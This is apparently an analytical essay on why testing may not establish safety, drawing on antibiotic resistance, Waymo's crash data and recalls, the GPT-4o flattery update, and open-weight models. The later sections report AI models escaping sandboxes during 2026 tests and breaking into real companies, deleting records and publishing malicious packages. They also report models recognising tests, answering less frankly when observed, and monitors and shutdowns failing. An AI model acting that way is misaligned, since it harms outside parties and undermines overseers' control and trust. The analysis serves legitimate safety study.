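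The rule of three assumes here that a test counts as an exposure. Suppose that an agent recognises a share *q* of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at its ordinary rate *p* in the rest. Each test then reveals a failure with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, so after *n* clean tests the upper bound is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

If the agent recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests as tests, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the tests give no bound, however many are run.

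A tester who does not know *q* cannot calculate the bound. Unannounced inspections and varied tests can reduce *q*, but evidence from ordinary use is better. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. But waiting for that evidence is dangerous where a failure in ordinary use could be disastrous.

Bacteria are easier to test than frontier AI in one respect, because a resistant strain does not deliberately appear susceptible. Laboratory results can still mislead, since conditions in a dish differ from those in a patient.

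### Whether resistance has been slow enough to manage

One could object that medicine has coped with resistance. *S. aureus* took about 40 years to show resistance to vancomycin, an antibiotic introduced in 1956. Chambers estimates that methicillin resistance took 25 to 30 years to reach a quarter of hospital strains. This gave doctors time to change drugs. Naghavi and colleagues find that global deaths from resistance rose only slightly between 1990 and 2019. In the high-income hospitals that Mo and colleagues studied, patients with resistant infections were hardly more likely to die than the others.

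This argument is good for places with reliable laboratories and alternative drugs, but much weaker elsewhere. Mo and colleagues found the largest effect on mortality in lower-middle-income countries. The Straits Times, summarising WHO's latest figures, reports that only 36% of countries have a laboratory able to test for all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* adds that 48% of countries sent no data to WHO's surveillance system for 2023, and about half of those that did send data lacked the means to produce reliable figures.

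Even rich countries have failed to measure resistance that was already common. In Denmark, 65 to 70% of *S. aureus* samples from infections caught outside hospitals between 1957 and 1966 were resistant to penicillin. Researchers published these results in 1969, in the first systematic study of the question. Doctors had long believed that *S. aureus* outside hospitals was mostly susceptible to penicillin, and some experts still recommended the drug against it in the early 1970s.

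The slow spread of methicillin resistance was also partly luck. Bacteria often carry the penicillinase gene on small loops of DNA that they readily pass to one another, but the gene for methicillin resistance sits on the main chromosome and seldom moves between strains. Researchers did not begin to understand how it moves until around 2000, so nobody in 1960 could have known that resistance would take decades to spread instead of six years.

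Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, which Naghavi and colleagues take as evidence of the value of preventing infections. Deaths among people aged 70 and over rose by more than 80%, and deaths attributable to methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* more than doubled, from about 57,000 to 130,000. The stable overall death toll is therefore not mainly a sign that resistance stopped spreading.

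Doctors can manage an adapting organism if it changes over years, if a laboratory can measure the change, and if another drug is ready. People may adapt to a rule before it takes effect, which leaves much less time to respond. An agent that recognises when it is being tested may show no trend in its results, which can stay perfect until it fails in use.

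## Driverless cars

A driverless car's record may go out of date because its developer keeps changing the software, whereas penicillin's did because bacteria changed. The best-documented case is Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software learned much of its driving from data, and engineers can count its crashes even though they cannot fully explain why it makes each decision.

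### The operational design domain

The developer of a driverless car writes down its operating envelope in advance. This *operational design domain* specifies on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds the car may drive itself. The developer can shrink it if a new danger appears.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software could slow the car and then drive it into the water. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it changed where and when its cars could operate, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Like the designers of the metal bridges, Waymo's engineers had to discover which conditions mattered.

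### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
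|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is then about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo had about 183 and human drivers would have had about 1,024, so the interval is narrower, at roughly 79% to 85%.

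The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

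Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type that fell least. This may be because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver can be hit from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. US regulators require the crash reports, Waymo publishes the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Insurance claims also support its findings. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that study with Waymo, so the study was not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types across all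 driverless operators. Its results agree with Waymo's on which types became rarer, but it did not use mileage, so it does not show how often the cars crash.

Critics mostly object to the human benchmark. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that the human crash rate varies with many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because of this difference.

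The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day either. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the about 32% of injury crashes that police never hear of, an adjustment that clearly favours Waymo. Without it, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the gap. That seems very unlikely, so the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on these streets is strong.

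### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need far more miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the US rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. (NHTSA is the federal road safety regulator.) By the rule of three, with a slightly more exact numerator, the number of miles without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse is

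$$n\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.02\times10^{-8}}\approx 294\text{ million}$$

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's 271 million miles were just short of both figures. Waymo had reported 220.6 million three months earlier, so at that pace it would have passed 294 million in August 2026. But the calculation assumes no deaths in those miles, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately from serious injuries. If one of its three serious crashes was fatal, the requirement rises to about 465 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

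The national rate is also a rough standard for a city taxi. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts each death once, although a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. A fleet that counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars needs a human benchmark counted the same way. That benchmark would be higher, so comparing the fleet with it would take fewer miles.

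Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive driverless cars enough before selling them to prove them safe, as measured by deaths. Waymo's mileage does not refute this, because its cars drove most of those miles while already in service. Passengers and other road users helped produce the evidence, much as the first million patients to take a new drug do.

Estimating the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough for about 96 deaths. At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, that would take 43 years. If its cars are safer than human drivers, it would take longer, because deaths would be rarer.

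### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Human drivers set a fairly easy target. At 25 mph, the current US rate is about one death every 4 million hours. Airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which is about 250 times as strict. For a car at 25 mph, that would mean fewer than one such failure in 25 billion miles. Demonstrating that would take 75 billion miles without a failure, which Waymo would need about 370 years to drive.

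Two papers from 1993 explain why better testing methods don't solve this problem. The first, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

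Engineers might hope to save time by fixing each fault they find and projecting the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini tried this with data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

From the first row to the last, test time grew almost twelvefold but mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, a mean time to failure 1,000 times as long would take roughly 500,000 times as much testing.

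The returns from testing diminish because testers find the most troublesome faults first. A fault that causes a failure every hour shows up on the first day, but a rare one can stay hidden for years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli made a similar projection for six experimental programs. They assumed that each program would keep improving at the rate seen in its early tests, and calculated how long testers would need to find the last fault they had to remove. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

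Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of these papers, although they reach the same conclusion. He adds that nobody can show in this way that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, now or in the near future. This is too pessimistic about cars, because Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough to show it for injuries, and Waymo had driven far more than that when Ladkin wrote.

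For the stricter target, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was called on, so plants needed separate protection as well. Cars already have seat belts and airbags, and a crash on a city street seldom kills more than a few people.

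### Whether old miles count after an update

Koopman argues that any change in the roads or update to the software, perhaps one a week, may invalidate earlier experience. Schäbe and Braband's rule that a bug fix makes a new component has the same consequence for updates. On this view, Waymo's 271 million miles should be divided among many software versions, most of which have short records.

Suppose that each release had to start again from zero. Waymo's fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week, so we can work out how long a perfect release would need to show that it was no worse than human drivers:

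| Outcome | Miles needed without one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.8 million | 1 to 2 days |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | about 4 weeks |
| Death | 294 million | about 17 months |

Cars could drive enough miles on a software release that lasted a week to establish a record on injuries, but not on deaths. If miles driven on earlier versions don't count at all, a company that frequently updates its software cannot show from driving alone that its current version kills fewer people.

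Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It says that separating them would leave too little data, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It also points out that studies of automatic emergency braking combine systems from several manufacturers. These are reasonable arguments for pooling the miles to measure how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far. Waymo assesses the safety of its next release separately, using tests before release and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

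The recent figures give pooling some support. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's total rose by about 51 million miles and 27 injury crashes. The rate for those months was 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, although the difference could easily be due to chance. There were no new serious crashes, so the total stayed at three. By the rule of three, the serious crash rate over those months was probably below 0.06 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.21. We could therefore discard every mile before April and reach the same conclusion about serious injuries, unless late police reports add more cases.

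A good average can still hide a bad release. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last *n* products all succeeded. An observer who starts with no opinion, and treats each product as an independent trial, should expect the next to succeed with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After 50 good releases, the probability that the next one is good is 51/52, or about 98%. At one release a week, we should still expect roughly one bad release in the following year. We could be more confident if each release changed very little. But Littlewood and Strigini note that small changes are less reassuring in software than in other engineering, and that some large systems reached a point where a fix was as likely to do harm as good.

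A statistician could compromise by counting each mile driven by the old software version as a fraction of a mile driven by the new one. If that fraction is a tenth, Waymo's 271 million miles count as 27 million, which is enough to estimate the rate of serious injuries but far too few to estimate the rate of deaths. The fraction is hard to choose because it should depend on how similar the two versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

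### Recalls

Waymo usually recalls its cars by sending them new software. It owns the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to find customers and persuade them to visit a garage. When it submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about school buses, every affected car already had the update. The fleet is therefore a partial exception to the Collingridge dilemma, because its software is still easy to change once it is widely used.

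| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck under tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles beside the road |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | Moved off before a school bus had finished its stop |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could drive into standing water on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Could enter closed freeway construction zones |
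| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

The numbers rise mainly because the fleet grew. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo estimated that all 1,212 vehicles had the defect, as expected, since they all run the same software. A fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars on the same day, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

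The failures also come in clusters. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into construction zones near Phoenix five times on 19 April 2026, and that seven drove between the cones of a closed lane near San Francisco on 18 May. Those seven cars ran the same software and met the same cones, so any calculation that treats the fleet's miles as independent will somewhat understate the uncertainty.

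Waymo had difficulty fixing this fault. In June NHTSA said that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, which suggests that the engineers had not settled on one explanation. From 16 June Waymo updated the software to detect and avoid these zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, but three cars drove into a coned-off lane a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

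The next day a Waymo car briefly drove onto a freeway shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed both November recalls on the 19th. Rivers (2026) says in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had already fixed one of the faults but had no remedy for the other.

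Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury. Any crashes would not have counted in its comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets. Waymo's good record on surface streets was not evidence of safety on freeways, where cars travel faster and crashes can do more harm. Two software updates had failed to remove the danger, but keeping the cars off freeways removed it immediately.

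## The GPT-4o update of 2025 and the recall of AI models

OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT, much as Waymo updates its taxis, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### What the tests missed

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer just because it agrees with them.

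OpenAI first attributed the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, but it thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

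Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding and general conversation. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, but also answers about subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

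The user trial was never likely to catch the fault, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial, which is a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. By Sunday, complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

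Three days is very fast feedback compared with the years it took to withdraw rofecoxib. But people noticed this fault because it was blatant. A slightly milder version of the update might have stayed in use for months, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April.

### Undoing a version and undoing its effects

The rollback restored the earlier software but did not undo the update's effects on people who had already used it. OpenAI accepted that the update could fuel anger, reinforce negative emotions and urge people to act on impulse. For example, the rollback on Tuesday would not have returned a job to someone who resigned on Saturday because ChatGPT had praised the idea.

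ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led 1 in 100,000 of them into a serious mistake, 5,000 people would have been affected. OpenAI doesn't estimate the real number in either of its accounts of the update. The number would be hard to find, because the company can see a conversation but usually not what the person does afterwards.

Rolling back the update also did not stop some people from gradually growing attached to GPT-4o. The attachment became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

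*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, for example at work. Some people objected mainly to losing the choice. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

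We can't tell from these figures how common attachment was, because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people who join a protest are not typical users. But the protest lasted for months. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had made newer models warmer in response to the protests, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because the company had brought the model back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so most users could not have chosen it. Even so, 0.1% of 500 million users is 500,000 people.

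*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment itself a safety problem, because a model that is good at emotional conversation can lead its users to oppose its removal. If so, GPT-4o became harder to withdraw the longer people used it, much as in the Collingridge dilemma. But I would not dismiss every protester on these grounds.

Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and losing it at short notice harmed them, as withdrawing a drug can harm patients who depend on it.

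### What counts as one unit

A drug company can specify exactly what is in a tablet, but "GPT-4o" is harder to define. The model had five major updates in its first year. ChatGPT's voice and image features run on different models with a similar base, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu adds that by September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked.

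Things outside a model also affect what it does. OpenAI's emergency repair in April changed only the model's instructions. A user's saved memories and tools such as web search can also change its responses.

Even if all of this stays the same, the answers vary. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Rewording the instructions or reordering the options can also make the same model switch between right and wrong answers, according to *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025).

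In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. Yet these five models succeeded in every family when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

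The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because each family began with a question that at least one model had got wrong. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the test used only single questions without tools, and longer tasks give errors more chances to occur. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of *m* correct steps in a row is 0.97^*m*. That is 89% for four steps, 54% for 20 and 5% for 100, unless someone or something catches the errors along the way.

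Something random can still be a stable unit. A die gives different numbers, but its probabilities stay the same from one roll to the next. The best candidate for a unit is therefore one response from a fixed combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings, with a known mix of requests. A cautious tester would start a new record if any of these changed.

ChatGPT can build up a new record of use quickly, because its hundreds of millions of users can have more conversations in a day than a fleet of taxis can make journeys in years. But harm from bad advice is often harder to detect than a car crash, which usually leaves a damaged car and a report. So even a billion conversations are weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed the harm.

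OpenAI offers software developers fixed, dated versions of some of its models. But according to Wu, it never kept a dated copy of the last GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and it closed developers' access to that version on 17 February 2026. Outside researchers can no longer test the version that many of the protesters wanted back.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could reverse the April update because people used GPT-4o on its servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model themselves. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete the copies they already have.

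A developer may not know where copies of its model are. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. For example, the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the original model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

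The Republican chairs of the two committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They say that foreign technology takes years to remove once it is deeply embedded. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports this as a forecast for AI models, but the chairs say that replacing the models themselves can take months.

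The companies estimate that replacing these models would take closer to months than years. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, and that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Companies could become more dependent on these models as they build more on them, but so far a company seems able to stop using one fairly easily.

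That only ends one company's use. A criminal with the same model can keep it, and the chairs say that anyone can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A developer therefore has to take precautions before it publishes the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced its new model's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it. This may help, but if others find a way to restore the ability, Moonshot cannot withdraw the model.

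Keeping the most capable models on company servers delays the problem by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each leading open-weight model a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions. Counting the labs' unreleased models would also lengthen the lag.

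If an ability turned out to be dangerous after a year of use, a company could still switch off its own model, but by then other people would probably have downloaded open-weight models with the same ability. This delay matters less for a fault like flattery, which depends more on how a company trains a model than on how capable the model is.

### The case for open weights

Because a downloaded model is permanent, it is also more stable than a hosted chatbot, so researchers can examine the same version for years and repeat one another's tests. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October with impressive scores, but Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check them until it released the weights. Even now, few outsiders can run a model this large. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte.

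Users of open-weight models also don't depend on one supplier, because the models keep working whatever their developer decides. By contrast, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) explains that the closure included versions that customers had adapted. Airbnb runs adapted Chinese models on servers in the United States and has paid the developers nothing. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Interconnects AI describes the savings as incredible once an open model can do a task.

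Some of GPT-4o's supporters now want this kind of independence. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, describes their proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. This would let attached users keep the model and researchers study why people became attached. It would also keep a model known for flattery in use, and nobody could correct every copy. OpenAI could wait for better evidence about these effects and publish the weights later, but it could not reverse the decision once people had downloaded them.

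## AI models that left their test environments in 2026

Developers test a model before release in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. In 2026 several companies found that models in sandboxes had reached the internet and broken into other people's systems. Unlike the GPT-4o update, which did harm after its release, these models did harm during the testing that was supposed to make release safe.

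### The break-ins by Claude models

The best-documented cases involve four versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Each was working on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so it turns off the safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic told Claude that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

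Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | Used up its computing budget |
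| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's systems | Recognised the company as real and stopped |

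Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. It quickly reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. The review missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6, which Anthropic found in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

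Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk, a tester would have had an 88% chance of seeing no break-in in 3,000 runs. But the risk was not evenly spread, and four of the six were runs of the same exercise. The models broke out when the network was open, the limits were unclear and they could not reach or crack their intended target. When Anthropic simulated similar conditions, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. That figure is probably too high, because the software running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the low average across all tests was a poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do in those conditions.

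Meta and Google had similar cases. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), in The Indian Express, reports that Google confirmed its models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

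### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment* (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Claude had been told it was offline, so it arguably had good reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

By September the company thought this explanation was too generous. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the output that way in only 1% of its actions.

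Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. But when investigators replayed the incident and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, compared with 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but a model that hides no evidence can still be less than frank when asked about its actions.

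The July report had also described the research model, the newest of the three it covered, as somewhat encouraging because it stopped by itself. Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It may have been likely to stop eventually, but the report's optimism was based on a single run that happened to end well.

Anthropic had not detected the problem in its tests before release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation and staff found that version more useful, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake, much as OpenAI did after releasing the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

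All of this comes from Anthropic's account of its own models, and the company relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the incidents separately.

### OpenAI's pause

The July attack on Hugging Face was larger than anything Anthropic reported. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and then announced new monitors. According to Fortune (2026), these were supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff would have to stop the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

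On 20 September a research model doing an information-search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, well inside the target. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

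The incident was serious, even though a few unauthorised questions to a chatbot seem fairly harmless, because it was the first that OpenAI had reported since its August improvements. Kahn infers that those improvements were insufficient and adds that this incident may not have been the only one. The research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

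In October OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also had its strongest models attack the new containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described this testing as continuous. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

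If the system works when OpenAI needs it, it will take thirty-five seconds instead of two and a half hours, which is about 250 times faster. Cutting off the internet is probably the more dependable change because, like Waymo's decision to leave the freeways, it removes a danger without requiring anyone to understand the fault. But many of OpenAI's released products have to use the internet, so a model's good behaviour offline is limited evidence about how it will behave for customers.

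### The operating envelope of a general system

Waymo can list the roads, weather and speeds allowed for its cars. The developer of a general AI model cannot list conditions of use in the same way, because the model can attempt almost any task someone can describe. The developer can still limit which machines, accounts and networks the model may access.

Anthropic wrote the instructions for the Claude exercises and Irregular set up the network, but the instructions did not name the systems that were in scope, so the model had to work that out. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. It also wants limits phrased as orders rather than facts. An order such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, which would make "You do not have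 internet access" false.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Instructions are an unreliable second layer. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder of the task's limits just before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40% of the time. Its own recent actions seemed to influence it more than the reminder did.

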